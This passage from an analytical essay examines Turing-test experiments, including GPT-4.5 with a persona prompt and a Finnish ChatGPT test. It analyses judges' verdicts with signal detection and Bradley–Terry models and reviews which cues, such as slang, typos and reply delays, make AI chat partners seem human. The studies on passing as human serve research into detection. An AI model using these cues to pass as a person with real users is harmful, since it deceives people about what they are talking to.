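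The San Diego experiment also gave the machine more guidance than the person it played against. The machine had detailed instructions on how to come across as human, refined over several experiments, while the person had one sentence telling them to be convincing. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

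## What it means when judges do worse than guessing

In San Diego, judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% expected if they could not tell it from a person. The judges must have noticed a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against, but they usually misjudged which was the human. Reversing their choices would have correctly identified the person in 73% of games.

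Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, so GPT-4.5 passes with 73%. They conclude that judges "could not reliably identify" the person, which is true, but the judges reliably misidentified the person. They also write that a machine with a 50% win rate in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a person, and GPT-4.5 exceeded that rate. Its result is stronger evidence that it can fool judges than a tie would have been, but it is also evidence that its conversations did not match the human participants' conversations.

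A score near 50% is harder to interpret. Judges may have seen no difference, or they may have seen one and disagreed about what it meant. If half of them took slang as a sign of a person and the other half took it as a sign of a machine, their combined score would be near 50%.

### Measuring sensitivity in a three-party test

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, can measure how well judges tell people from machines. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from their tendency to favor one answer. In the imitation game, each witness gives the judge an impression of how human they seem. These impressions vary, since the same person can be lively in one conversation and dull in the next. The theory assumes that the impressions human witnesses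 make follow a bell curve, and that the machine's follow another of the same width.

Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (the usual measure of a bell curve's width). It is zero if the curves coincide, positive if people usually seem more human than the machine, and negative if the machine usually seems more human than people.

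In a three-party test, the judge compares two impressions and picks the witness who seems more human. The difference between two independent impressions varies more than either does alone, and its standard deviation is √2 times as large. Sensitivity therefore follows from the share of games in which judges are right:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

Here z, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into standard deviations above or below the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Judges picked the person over GPT-4.5 with its persona in 69 of 254 games, or 27%. The z value is −0.61, and multiplying it by √2 gives a d′ of −0.86. The table applies the same formula to all the machines in the five-minute games.

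| Machine | Games the machine won | Judge correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 185 of 254 | 27% | −0.86 |
| LLaMa with persona | 139 of 247 | 44% | −0.22 |
| LLaMa without persona | 47 of 123 | 62% | +0.42 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 50 of 141 | 65% | +0.53 |
| ELIZA | 31 of 133 | 77% | +1.03 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 27 of 125 | 78% | +1.11 |

Judges separated GPT-4.5 with its persona from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA from people, but they usually labelled GPT-4.5 as the human. The persona caused this reversal, since judges usually got the labels right when GPT-4.5 played without it. LLaMa's d′ of −0.22 combines two groups of participants with opposite results, about +0.16 among the students and −0.54 on Prolific.

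The exact values depend on the two curves being equally wide. This is doubtful, since one model with one persona may well vary less than hundreds of different people. Unequal widths would change the size of d′ but not its sign.

### How a judge can get the labels backwards

GPT-4.5's negative d′ most likely means that judges took a real difference between the witnesses as a sign that the wrong one was human. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges of text, similarly interprets negative values to mean that the judge finds AI texts less AI-like than human ones. Stanislaw and Todorov give two other explanations for a negative d′. One is chance, which is not plausible for GPT-4.5's result over 254 games. The other is "response confusion", when people give one answer but mean the other. That doesn't fit either, because judges from the same groups used the same screen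 to pick the person over ELIZA in 77% of games.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of this. They distinguish encoding, the information in a text about who wrote it, from readout, the judge's use of that information. They collected 119 pairs of answers to questions about short social stories, each pair with one answer by a person and one by GPT-4. A simple statistical model correctly classified the answers 98% of the time from features such as length and typos, so the texts contained nearly all the information a judge needed.

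The researchers then used GPT-4 itself as the judge. It tended to choose the longer answer whether they asked it to pick the AI's or the human's, and it was usually right when asked for the AI's and usually wrong when asked for the human's. Each pair contained one answer of each kind, so the two questions were logically the same, yet d′ was 0.79 for the first and −1.11 for the second. Zhao and colleagues calculate d′ in a way that makes it √2 times larger than in the table above, so −1.11 becomes about −0.78 on the table's scale, close to the San Diego judges' result with GPT-4.5.

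The human judges in this study did not get the labels backwards. When the AI answers came from the newer GPT-5, they did better when asked to find the AI (0.54 on the table's scale) than when asked to find the human (0.19). The San Diego judges had to find the human, so the wording of the question may have made their task harder. But the wording is unlikely to explain a negative score, since they did well against ELIZA with the same question.

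### Why 54% counted as a pass

Scores in a two-party test also depend on the judge's criterion, which is how human a witness has to seem before the judge answers "human". Sensitivity is the part of the difference that remains once the criterion is taken out:

d′ = z(share of people judged human) − z(share of machines judged human)

The criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with its sign reversed. If "human" counts as "yes", a negative c means that judges lean towards "human", and a positive c means that they lean towards "machine".

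In the 2024 experiment, judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games and people human in 67%. The corresponding z values are 0.10 and 0.44. They give a d′ of 0.34, which means the judges could tell GPT-4 from people slightly, and a c of −0.27, which means they leaned towards answering "human". Each judge met only one witness, so these figures describe the judges as a group.

Jones and Bergen nevertheless concluded that GPT-4 had passed. They had decided in advance that it would pass if its score did not differ significantly from 50% while ELIZA's was clearly lower. GPT-4's score met the first condition, with a plausible range of 44% to 63%, and ELIZA's met the second. Judges who called GPT-4 human were also 73% confident on average, which suggests that they weren't just guessing. But people were judged human more often than GPT-4 was, and the difference was statistically significant. Both findings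 are correct, because a score of 50% in a two-party test does not mean that judges can't tell a machine from a person.

The next table shows why. It keeps d′ at 0.34 and changes only the criterion.

| Judges' criterion | People judged human | GPT-4 judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter than in the experiment | 50% | 37% |
| As in the experiment | 67% | 54% |
| More lenient than in the experiment | 90% | 83% |

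GPT-4 would have scored well below half and failed with stricter judges, even though they would have been no better at telling it from people, and it would have passed easily with lenient ones. In every row, GPT-4 would be indistinguishable from people only if its score matched theirs.

Sensitivity also lets us compare the two formats. If judges had the same d′ of 0.34 in a three-party test, they would pick the person in about 60% of games, so GPT-4 would win about 40%. This prediction is rough because judges may ask different questions when they have two witnesses to compare.

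The overall share of correct answers has a similar weakness, because it combines correct verdicts on machines with those on people. Jones and Bergen therefore recalculated some results from their 2023 public game using a separate d′ for each judge. This did not meaningfully change their findings about which kinds of people judged well.

### A convincing machine or unconvincing people

Like the win rate, sensitivity can't show whether the machine or the people are responsible for a result. Jones and Bergen knew of this problem in 2024, and they said they used a two-party test partly because it removes "the confound of the third player's humanlikeness".

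The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rank tennis players and, more recently, chatbots, makes the problem precise. It gives every contestant a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict who will win. In the imitation game, a witness's strength is their humanlikeness, or how well they match what judges expect of a human:

log(machine's wins ÷ machine's losses) = machine's humanlikeness − person's humanlikeness

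The left side is the log-odds of picking the machine. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 185 games and lost 69, a ratio of 2.68, whose natural logarithm is 0.99. The win rate can determine only this number. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged.

Suppose an ordinary person chatting with a friend scores zero for humanlikeness. The people in San Diego may have scored zero and GPT-4.5 0.99, in which case the machine seemed more human than people normally do. Or GPT-4.5 may have scored zero and the people −0.99, because they were bored, distracted or unsure what to say to a stranger. The model predicts a 73% win rate for GPT-4.5 in both cases, so no number of additional games of the same kind would show which is true.

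Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a contestant as the reference and setting its strength to zero. If the San Diego participants are the reference, GPT-4.5 has a strength of 0.99 and ELIZA has a strength of −1.19, and the model predicts that judges would prefer GPT-4.5 to ELIZA in about 90% of direct contests. The choice of zero is a convention, so it doesn't show that the participants were typical of people in general.

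Judges are part of the problem too. All six machines won less often among the students than on Prolific, by 0.3 to 0.9 in log-odds. Jones and Bergen found that student judges did better with nearly every questioning strategy, and took this to mean they were better judges. But the same pattern would appear if the student witnesses were more convincing, since students judged only other students. Having each group judge the other's witnesses would separate these explanations.

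In San Diego, people competed only against machines, so their humanlikeness can be compared only indirectly. Adding games between two people would let researchers estimate how much individuals differ and whether GPT-4.5 beats even the most convincing of them. Researchers could also pair ordinary volunteers with people who had been coached or given a good reason to try. If judges picked the coached people in 73% of those games, the statistical model would rate them level with GPT-4.5, and coaching alone would be enough to close the gap.

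This prediction assumes that humanlikeness works like a single scale. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model fails when preferences go in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. For example, a machine that uses a lot of slang might seem more human than a formal writer, who beats someone who jokes, who beats the machine. Researchers would need to test coached people directly against GPT-4.5 to check the prediction.

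Another remedy is to have judges rate each witness separately as well as choose between them. If people got the same ratings beside GPT-4.5 as beside ELIZA, and GPT-4.5 got higher ratings than they did, the machine's performance would better explain the result. If people got low ratings whichever machine they were paired with, their own performance would be the more likely cause, though strict judges could also produce low ratings.

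*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) collected separate verdicts of this kind from 50 readers, who each read 50 transcripts of two-party games. The readers judged GPT-4o human 84% of the time when its prompt told it to write informally and make spelling mistakes, compared with 73% for real people. These readers, too, tended to reverse the labels (d′ = −0.38). But they still judged most of the people human, so GPT-4o's higher rate doesn't mean that people in general seemed unconvincing. GPT-4.5's human opponents in San Diego may also have seemed convincing, but the judges there had to choose between two witnesses and never gave a separate verdict on the person.

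## The cues judges use and which of them mislead

To explain why judges preferred GPT-4.5 to people, researchers need to know which cues the judges relied on. A cue is any feature of a conversation that a judge treats as a sign of a human or a machine, such as a typo or a slow reply. Researchers look for cues in the questions judges ask, the reasons they give afterwards and the transcripts. These three sources often give different results, because a judge can ask a good question and ignore the answer, or give a reason unrelated to who wrote the messages.

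### What judges ask

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in the five-minute San Diego games, and a single game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the witness's day or job. In 50% they probed social and emotional qualities, such as opinions, humour and experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they checked whether the witness knew about the weather or what was on the screen. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, although Turing's sample questions included a sum.

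Judges rarely used the approaches associated with correct verdicts. They did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. They did worst when they asked about the weather or about human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models were trained on so much text about being in love, or feeling the wind on one's face, that they can easily imitate someone who has felt these things.

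Jones and Bergen's earlier results make this explanation less convincing. In their 2024 two-party test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for all verdicts. Such questions also worked well in their 2023 public game, as did writing in a language other than English. Yet GPT-4's training data also included plenty of writing about love. GPT-4.5 may make better use of its training data, but the choice of opponents may also matter. A quarter of the judges in 2024 faced ELIZA, which cannot talk sensibly about feelings, so questions about feelings could have raised the 75% figure without helping judges identify GPT-4.

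Jones and Bergen describe the 2024 data as "purely correlational". The judges chose their own questions, and someone who thinks of typing nonsense may be a better judge regardless of what they type. Sometimes the judge has made up their mind before asking. Judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right 80% of the time, probably because many of them had already spotted the machine. To find out whether an approach works, researchers would have to assign it to judges at random.

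### What judges say decided them

In San Diego, 27% of the reasons judges gave concerned linguistic style, such as a typo or "humanly" language. Another 23% concerned the interaction, such as a witness avoiding questions or one conversation flowing better. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Few judges mentioned knowledge or reasoning. In the 2024 test, only 10% did, compared with 43% who mentioned style.

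Judges were most often right when they cited how directly a witness handled questions or what the witness didn't know. One judge complained that a witness "always asks question back". Another picked a witness as the human for not knowing something the judge thought any AI would know. Lack of knowledge was a useful cue even though the persona prompt told the models not to show too much knowledge, so perhaps they still showed too much.

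ELIZA may explain much of the result for question handling, because it constantly turns a judge's words into questions. Judges usually recognised ELIZA, so a complaint about returned questions would look like a reliable reason even if it were useless against GPT-4.5. That reason isn't reliable for people, since a judge at Reading in 2008 took a student for a machine after the student kept returning questions.

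The stylistic reasons judges give for their verdicts contradict one another. In the 2023 public game, Jones and Bergen found that judges called witnesses machines for being too formal and too informal, too wordy and too brief, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. Judges who mistook a machine for a human often mentioned slang and abbreviations. Those who correctly identified a human rarely did, and more often mentioned a plausible life story. The difference in slang may only mean that the machines used more of it.

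These reasons are brief, and judges wrote them after reaching a verdict, so they may be justifications for choices made on other grounds. They are also hard to classify. In the 2024 test, two people independently labelled the same 100 games. On average, about two-thirds of one person's labels for judges' strategies matched the other's, but only about half of the labels for reasons did. Zhao and colleagues partly avoid the problem by predicting judges' choices from features of the written answers, and they compare the results with what judges say.

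### The Finnish test

The clearest example of a misleading cue comes from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen describe a three-party test they ran in Finnish in May 2026, with 36 participants and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They expected judges to recognise the model because models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In an earlier imitation game between people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority.

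Everyone played judge and witness at the same time. The judge sent a question to a person and to the machine, and the two answers appeared together, so neither witness could seem suspiciously fast. The judge then picked which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes.

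Segersven and Henttonen asked the model to write its own persona prompt, so that their prompt-writing skill would affect the result less. They added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the person's. This stopped judges from using length as a cue, but it may have made the machine harder to identify.

They measured accuracy with the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

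The ratio is the number of correct verdicts minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, so it ranges from −1 if every verdict is incorrect to 1 if every verdict is correct. A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, a ratio of 0.03. The judges also made 178 judgments on individual questions, of which 66 were correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02.

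The machine passed because the final ratio did not differ significantly from zero, the criterion Segersven and Henttonen had set in advance. But with only 36 verdicts, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. The judges may have been moderately good at finding the person, and the test was too small to detect it.

An overall ratio near zero also hides large differences between the cues. Segersven and Henttonen sorted the 178 judgments by the main reason the judge gave.

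| Basis of the judgment | Examples | Judgments | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | slang, grammar, typos, colloquial forms | 58 | −0.35 |
| Selfhood | memories, emotions, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Technical knowledge | known strengths and weaknesses of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical situation | what a witness can see or feel | 14 | 0.00 |
| Earlier answers | consistency over the conversation | 9 | −0.11 |

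Only the result for language is firm. The ratio for technical knowledge is the highest, but it is based on 24 judgments and falls just short of statistical significance. Judgments based on selfhood did significantly better than the other judgments combined, but many of those others went wrong because of language, and 0.14 is not far from what guessing could produce.

Half of the judges nevertheless started with language, and 30 of the 36 relied on it at least once. When one group of people imitates another, the imitators often give themselves away by getting the local way of speaking wrong, and Segersven and Henttonen report that language has consistently been the most accurate basis for judgment in such games. But ChatGPT wrote colloquial Finnish well enough that this cue misled the judges.

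Sixteen judges mentioned *puhekieli*, or spoken Finnish, in 23 judgments, and they always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. Tossing a coin in the 17 decided cases would produce a result this bad only about once in 850 attempts, although the result is a little less striking because some judges appear more than once. The other 155 judgments have a ratio of 0.06, with 64 correct and 55 incorrect.

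In one exchange, the judge asked both witnesses what tips they would give their 10-year-old self. The first answered that things don't always work out, and that you shouldn't stress about what others think and should do what you like even if it's a bit embarrassing. The second advised starting to exercise earlier, not rushing to choose a career, and investing in Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge picked the first as the human because its answer was missing a comma and used the word "mee", a colloquial form of the verb "to go".

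Segersven and Henttonen use this exchange to illustrate how language misled judges, which implies that the first witness was the machine. The question was sensible and drew usefully different answers. The first would suit almost any child, while the second is more specific and sounds like someone with regrets. That difference wouldn't have settled the matter, since wishing one had bought Bitcoin is a common enough joke for a model to reproduce. But the judge didn't mention the content and relied on spelling and punctuation, which a model can easily vary.

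Judges who had used selfhood or physical situation as a cue at least once were less confident in their final verdicts than those who had not. Selfhood was a more accurate cue than language, so confidence was a poor guide to which cues worked.

The two researchers classified the judgments independently and disagreed about 69 of the 178, then settled those by discussion. Their agreement was moderate (0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so other researchers might get different figures from those in the table. The count for colloquial Finnish is more reliable because it depends on a term that the judges wrote. But judges again chose their own strategies, and the sample was small, partly because only 36 of the 66 people who registered completed the experiment.

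### What separates people from machines in the transcripts

Judges can fail because people and machines write alike (weak encoding) or because judges overlook the differences (poor readout). *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined both in live group chats. In groups of three, 786 people ranked survival items, discussed ethical dilemmas or wrote creatively, without being told that some of their teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, they labelled each teammate as human, AI or unsure. They labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, and 28% of the human teammates as AI. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.12, too close to zero to rule out guessing.

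The chats contained far more information than this. In groups of two people and one AI, a statistical model using features of the messages identified the AI 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. The model did equally well without timing information.

One useful cue was conversational style, a measure of how chatty someone's wording is, but participants misread it. When a teammate's style was one standard deviation more conversational and everything else was equal, the odds that the teammate was AI rose about elevenfold, while participants' odds of calling that teammate AI fell by about a fifth. The agents also used fewer grammatical words such as "the" and "of", but participants' verdicts did not reliably follow this cue.

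Participants were more likely to label fast repliers as AI. But in the groups with two people and one AI, reply time did not reliably distinguish the AI agents from the people. Across all the groups, the agents were slower than the people, though that comparison combines different kinds of groups.

Participants misread style, but their main problem was that they hardly used the available information. All the measured features together accounted for very little of the variation in whom they called AI. Unlike judges in an imitation game, they were working on a task and had no reason to look for a machine until the end. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a warning might have changed the result.

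Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, examined the San Diego transcripts, where judges were looking for the machine from the start. They considered using the judges' own reasons to identify cues, but found them inconsistent and very often wrong. Instead, they gave GPT-5 pairs of conversations from 557 games and asked it to pick the human and explain its choice. They condensed its 2,735 explanations into 32 traits, and had GPT-5 rate every witness on each trait from 1 to 5. A statistical model then learned how much weight to give each rating:

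log-odds that the witness is human = constant + sum of (weight × rating)

Using the 16 most informative traits, the model classified 77% of witnesses correctly, whereas human judges were right in 55% of the same games. The model had the advantage of training on hundreds of labeled conversations, while each judge saw only four pairs. The table lists some of the model's weights, and the last column shows how one extra point on the rating scale changes the odds that the witness is human if the other ratings stay the same.

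| Trait | Weight | Odds of being human |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | +1.37 | × 3.9 |
| Typos and uneven punctuation | +0.71 | × 2.0 |
| Lower-case letters | +0.47 | × 1.6 |
| Impatience | +0.26 | × 1.3 |
| Admitting ignorance | +0.12 | × 1.1 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 | × 0.8 |
| Playful humour | −0.31 | × 0.7 |
| Natural follow-up questions | −0.43 | × 0.7 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 | × 0.6 |
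| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 | × 0.5 |

Typos and slang both make a message seem casual, but in these games typos were evidence of a person and slang was evidence of a machine. A judge who treats all informality as human will therefore be misled by slang. The difference probably arose because the games included models with and without a persona. Models without one tend to write long, tidy messages, which would make brevity and typos look human, while models with the persona were instructed to use slang.

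That mixture also makes the weights less useful to a judge facing GPT-4.5 with its persona, because brevity is a much weaker cue when the machine has been told to be brief. Hasan and colleagues warn that the weights are not a universal measure of humanlikeness. However, the score calculated from them also distinguished people from AI in a separate set of conversations about cancer, so it reflects more than the peculiarities of one experiment.

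### Changing one cue at a time

Typos can correlate with human verdicts without causing them. To test whether typos cause the verdict, an experimenter has to add them to a witness's messages and change nothing else. Few experiments have done this within the imitation game.

In their 2023 public game, Jones and Bergen compared three pairs of prompts that differed in how many spelling and grammar mistakes the model should make. In every pair, judges took the model for human more often when the prompt called for more mistakes. The rates rose from 20% to 24%, from 12% to 39%, and from 35% to 50%.

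The first difference is small enough to be chance, and the 12% comes from only 16 games. The software also gave more games to whichever machines were doing well, so a version that started badly had little opportunity to recover. These results also don't show that a sloppier machine always does better. Jones and Bergen produced their best prompt by slightly editing another to make it less informal, and its success rate was 50%, compared with 39% for the original. Similar edits to other prompts did not have the same effect.

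Typos seem to have the opposite effect when people know they are talking to a chatbot. *Beyond Words* (Zhou and Hu, 2024) reviews earlier experiments and reports that most found chatbots seemed less human when they made typing errors. A likely reason is that people who already know the writer is a chatbot see a typo only as a flaw in the program. Judges in an imitation game can use the same mistake as evidence of whether the writer is human.

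The evidence on reply delay also comes mainly from people who knew they were talking to chatbots. According to Zhou and Hu's review, people found chatbots more humanlike when they paused before replying than when they answered almost instantly. In their own preliminary experiment, Zhou and Hu used the same text generator for three chatbots and changed only how the words appeared on the screen. One typed rapidly, another hesitated, and a third hesitated and visibly corrected itself. Participants preferred the one that corrected itself and called it "natural". Many found the rapid one so fast that it seemed "unreal", but participants least liked the one that hesitated without correcting itself, which they described as "dumb" and "robotic". A pause may therefore seem human only when it has an apparent cause, such as a change of mind.

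Yan and colleagues instructed some agents to support their teammates and others to contradict them. Participants noticed the difference and trusted the contrarian agents less, rating them 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6 for the supportive ones. But they were no better at telling either kind from a person. A cue can thus change how much people like or trust a witness without helping them identify it.

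The evidence on length and formality is even thinner, because experimenters usually change them along with other features. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) combined response speed, text length and emoji use into a single treatment, so its results can't be attributed to any one of them. Hasan and colleagues trained models to score higher on all 16 of their traits at once, and people who then compared chatbots side by side judged a trained model more humanlike. Brief, casual replies increased the most, but other traits changed too.

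Changing one cue without changing others is difficult. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested prompts that told chatbots to use particular kinds of language, and found that the chatbots' messages did not reliably contain the requested cues. It attributes the mismatch between intended and perceived personality to cues being "deeply intertwined" and affecting one another. A model told to make more typos may also write shorter messages or adopt a different tone, and any of these could explain a change in judges' verdicts. A program that inserts typos into finished messages would avoid this problem, much as Zhou and Hu changed the typing without changing the text generator.

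## The view that passing shows capability

The oldest view of the imitation game is that a machine shows capability by passing. The San Diego judges seldom tested what a witness knew or could work out, and seldom mentioned knowledge when they explained their verdicts, so those verdicts look like poor evidence of capability. Defenders of the view reply that keeping up a conversation is difficult whatever the judge asks about.

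### Turing's argument

Turing didn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A typed conversation can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour", from sonnets to chess.
2. A judge who may ask anything will discover any important ability that the machine lacks.
3. So if judges can't tell the machine from a person, it can do in conversation what a person can do.
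4. People credit one another with thought because of what they say and do, since nobody can inspect another mind.
5. It would therefore be inconsistent to call the person intelligent and deny it of the machine.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their three-party study, Jones and Bergen (2025) summarize the conclusion in much the same way. The argument applies only to machines that pass. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, so a machine that fails may still be intelligent.

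The second step is a claim about judges, and Turing knew that judges vary. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. A machine can impress only people who haven't worked out its rules. Gonçalves thinks this is why Turing wanted ordinary people as judges. Once a machine can do a task, experts tend to decide that the task never needed intelligence, a habit known as the AI effect. Turing also expected ordinary people's way of talking about machines to change, and experts might be too close to the machines to notice the change.

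Gonçalves also argues that Turing's test excludes any machine built specifically to pass it. Turing hoped that a machine would pick up human fallibility as a by-product of learning. In a 1951 lecture he said that arranging a machine's education so that it grew into a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating". On this reading, ELIZA never qualified, and GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt probably doesn't either, since Jones and Bergen chose that prompt after trying several on real judges.

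Turing's words don't support such a strict rule. His 1950 paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to confuse the judge, and in 1952 he allowed the machine all sorts of tricks. He seems to have objected to people doing the machine's thinking for it, and a page of instructions on slang and punctuation does only part of that thinking.

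### Block, French, and Hayes and Ford

The philosopher Ned Block argued against the third step in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message from the judge, it finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and sends the next line. The machine would pass but understand nothing, because the people who compiled the conversations did all the thinking.

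The best reply is that the list would be too long for the machine to store. Suppose a judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, which is far too few. In the five-minute San Diego games, the median conversation had eight messages, about four of them from the judge, so the machine would need 1,000⁴ replies, or a trillion, for the last turn alone. In the 15-minute games, with about eleven messages from the judge, it would need 10³³. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so it can't be storing such a list and must be composing its replies in some way that needs less storage.

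Block's machine only has to be possible in principle to refute the definition of intelligence as passing the test. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that passing is good evidence of ability, because nobody could build such a machine. Short games are weaker evidence than long ones because a machine needs fewer stored replies to pass them, and a thousand would be enough for a single exchange.

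In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French accepted that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he complained that the test detects only human intelligence. He compared it to a test for flight on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. A machine passes only if nobody can tell it from a seagull on radar, so a helicopter fails. He also thought a judge could always expose a machine by asking about associations that people form without noticing. Most people would agree that "Flugly" is a poor name for a glamorous film star and a better one for a teddy bear, but they couldn't say how they know. French believed that only a machine that had lived a human life would answer as they do.

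Turing could accept the seagull example, since he never said that a machine must pass to be intelligent. The argument about associations was a prediction, and language models have weakened it. They learn which words go together from enormous amounts of human writing, and may pick up many such associations without human experiences such as owning a teddy bear.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that Turing's design is imprecise, since he describes several different games. They also thought the test was biased towards one species, and that it was circular because nobody can define "human conversational competence" except as whatever it takes to pass. And they noted that a machine passes when judges fail to find a difference, which is a negative result and hard to confirm.

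Gonçalves replies that Turing was writing a thought experiment, and that the several games all illustrate how a digital computer might imitate anything. The emphasis on language came from Turing's critics. He had been content with chess until 1949, when the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that it was too rule-bound to prove much. This is a fair defence of Turing, but it is less help to someone running an actual experiment, where the time limit, the pay and the choice of witnesses may all change the result.

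The objection about negative results has a statistical answer. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to show that their judges could detect an obvious difference, and GPT-4.5's 73% is a positive result that doesn't depend on failing to find one. But that figure doesn't fit Turing's third step, which is about a machine that judges cannot tell from a person. Judges did tell GPT-4.5 from the people, but they picked the wrong one as human. Inferring ability from this result requires assuming that whatever made GPT-4.5 seem more human was an ability.

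### Social intelligence and the talk of a community

Jones and Bergen suggest that people now regard social intelligence as the hardest part of being human for a machine to imitate, since computers long ago mastered arithmetic and chess. They also think the test has an advantage over the usual benchmarks because a judge can follow up a weak answer, whereas a model may have memorised a benchmark's fixed questions. Still, they conclude only that the test directly measures humanlikeness and is at most one piece of evidence about intelligence among others.

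The sociologist Harry Collins gives a more detailed account of what conversation requires. He calls the ability to talk like a member of a community "interactional expertise", and a person can have it without being able to do what the members do. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to discuss their experiments fluently but still be unable to run one. Collins holds that this is real expertise because much of it is tacit, meaning that people learn it by taking part in the community's conversations and could not write it down as rules.

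Collins and other sociologists have spent two decades testing this view with imitation games in which every player is human and an outsider tries to pass as a member of a group. According to *Cultural Competence in Context*, judges catch the impostor when their knowledge of what distinguishes members exceeds the impostor's fluency. The paper uses Collins's account to argue that Block and others who call passing mere surface mimicry underrate how much competence fluent talk requires. The account also partly answers the charge of circularity, because one can describe what a member of a community knows without mentioning the test.

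The best example of such knowledge deciding a game comes from rock climbing. In Otto Segersven and Ilkka Arminen's *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (2025), a language model used climbers' slang fluently and had its facts right, but it could not talk convincingly about bodily experience, such as fear on the wall or the discipline of training. Its style did not make up for this.

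This result supports the idea that the game can detect a missing competence, but it poses a problem for Collins's view. If people can learn a community's talk without its practice, a model trained on a great deal of climbers' writing should do well in the game. Writing may leave out what a person learns by spending time with climbers, or this model may have had a poor prompt, and one test cannot show which explanation is right.

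In the later Finnish game, which had no particular topic, the few questions about physical surroundings didn't help the judges. A climber knows what fear at height is like and can recognise a false description of it. Strangers who have only living in Finland in common have fewer such experiences to ask about. Segersven and his co-author Pentti Henttonen therefore treat the game as a test of competence in one social world at a time, rather than a general test of machine intelligence.

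### Whether tricks alone could beat a person

Readers may suspect that the persona prompt let GPT-4.5 win through superficial tricks, such as dropping its full stops. Jones and Bergen respond that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than the real person it is compared with, not just plausibly human. They conclude that models may fail for superficial reasons but "cannot succeed on the basis of these tricks alone".

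A machine can beat a person in a Turing-style test through surface features alone, because people don't all write as judges expect. If a judge takes slang as the mark of a human and the person writes in careful sentences, the machine can win just by using slang. If people already had every surface feature that judges look for, tricks could only bring the machine level with them, and it would need something deeper to win.

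However, a machine that talked nonsense would not pass just by using slang. Rahimov and colleagues' very small model lost most of its games against real people even with a persona. GPT-4.5 did much better than LLaMa with the same persona and the same judges, so the model itself also mattered. The difference could be in general ability or in skill at staying in character.

The longer San Diego experiment gives a reason to doubt that passing reflects general ability. GPT-5 came out about a year after LLaMa-3.1 and is much more capable, yet with the same persona the two did about equally well. These results suggest that a machine needs enough competence to keep up a sensible conversation, but that extra ability beyond that point does little to help it pass.

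### ELIZA against GPT-4o

Jones and Bergen's two baseline machines, ELIZA and GPT-4o, provide a direct check on whether judges reward ability. GPT-4o received a brief instruction to convince the judge that it was human, along with background information about the game and the news. Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of its games and GPT-4o in 21%.

GPT-4o can write software and explain a legal contract, so if judges were choosing the more able witness, it should have scored far above ELIZA. GPT-4.5 without its persona did better than GPT-4o, at 36%, but its lead over ELIZA was not statistically reliable in either participant group alone.

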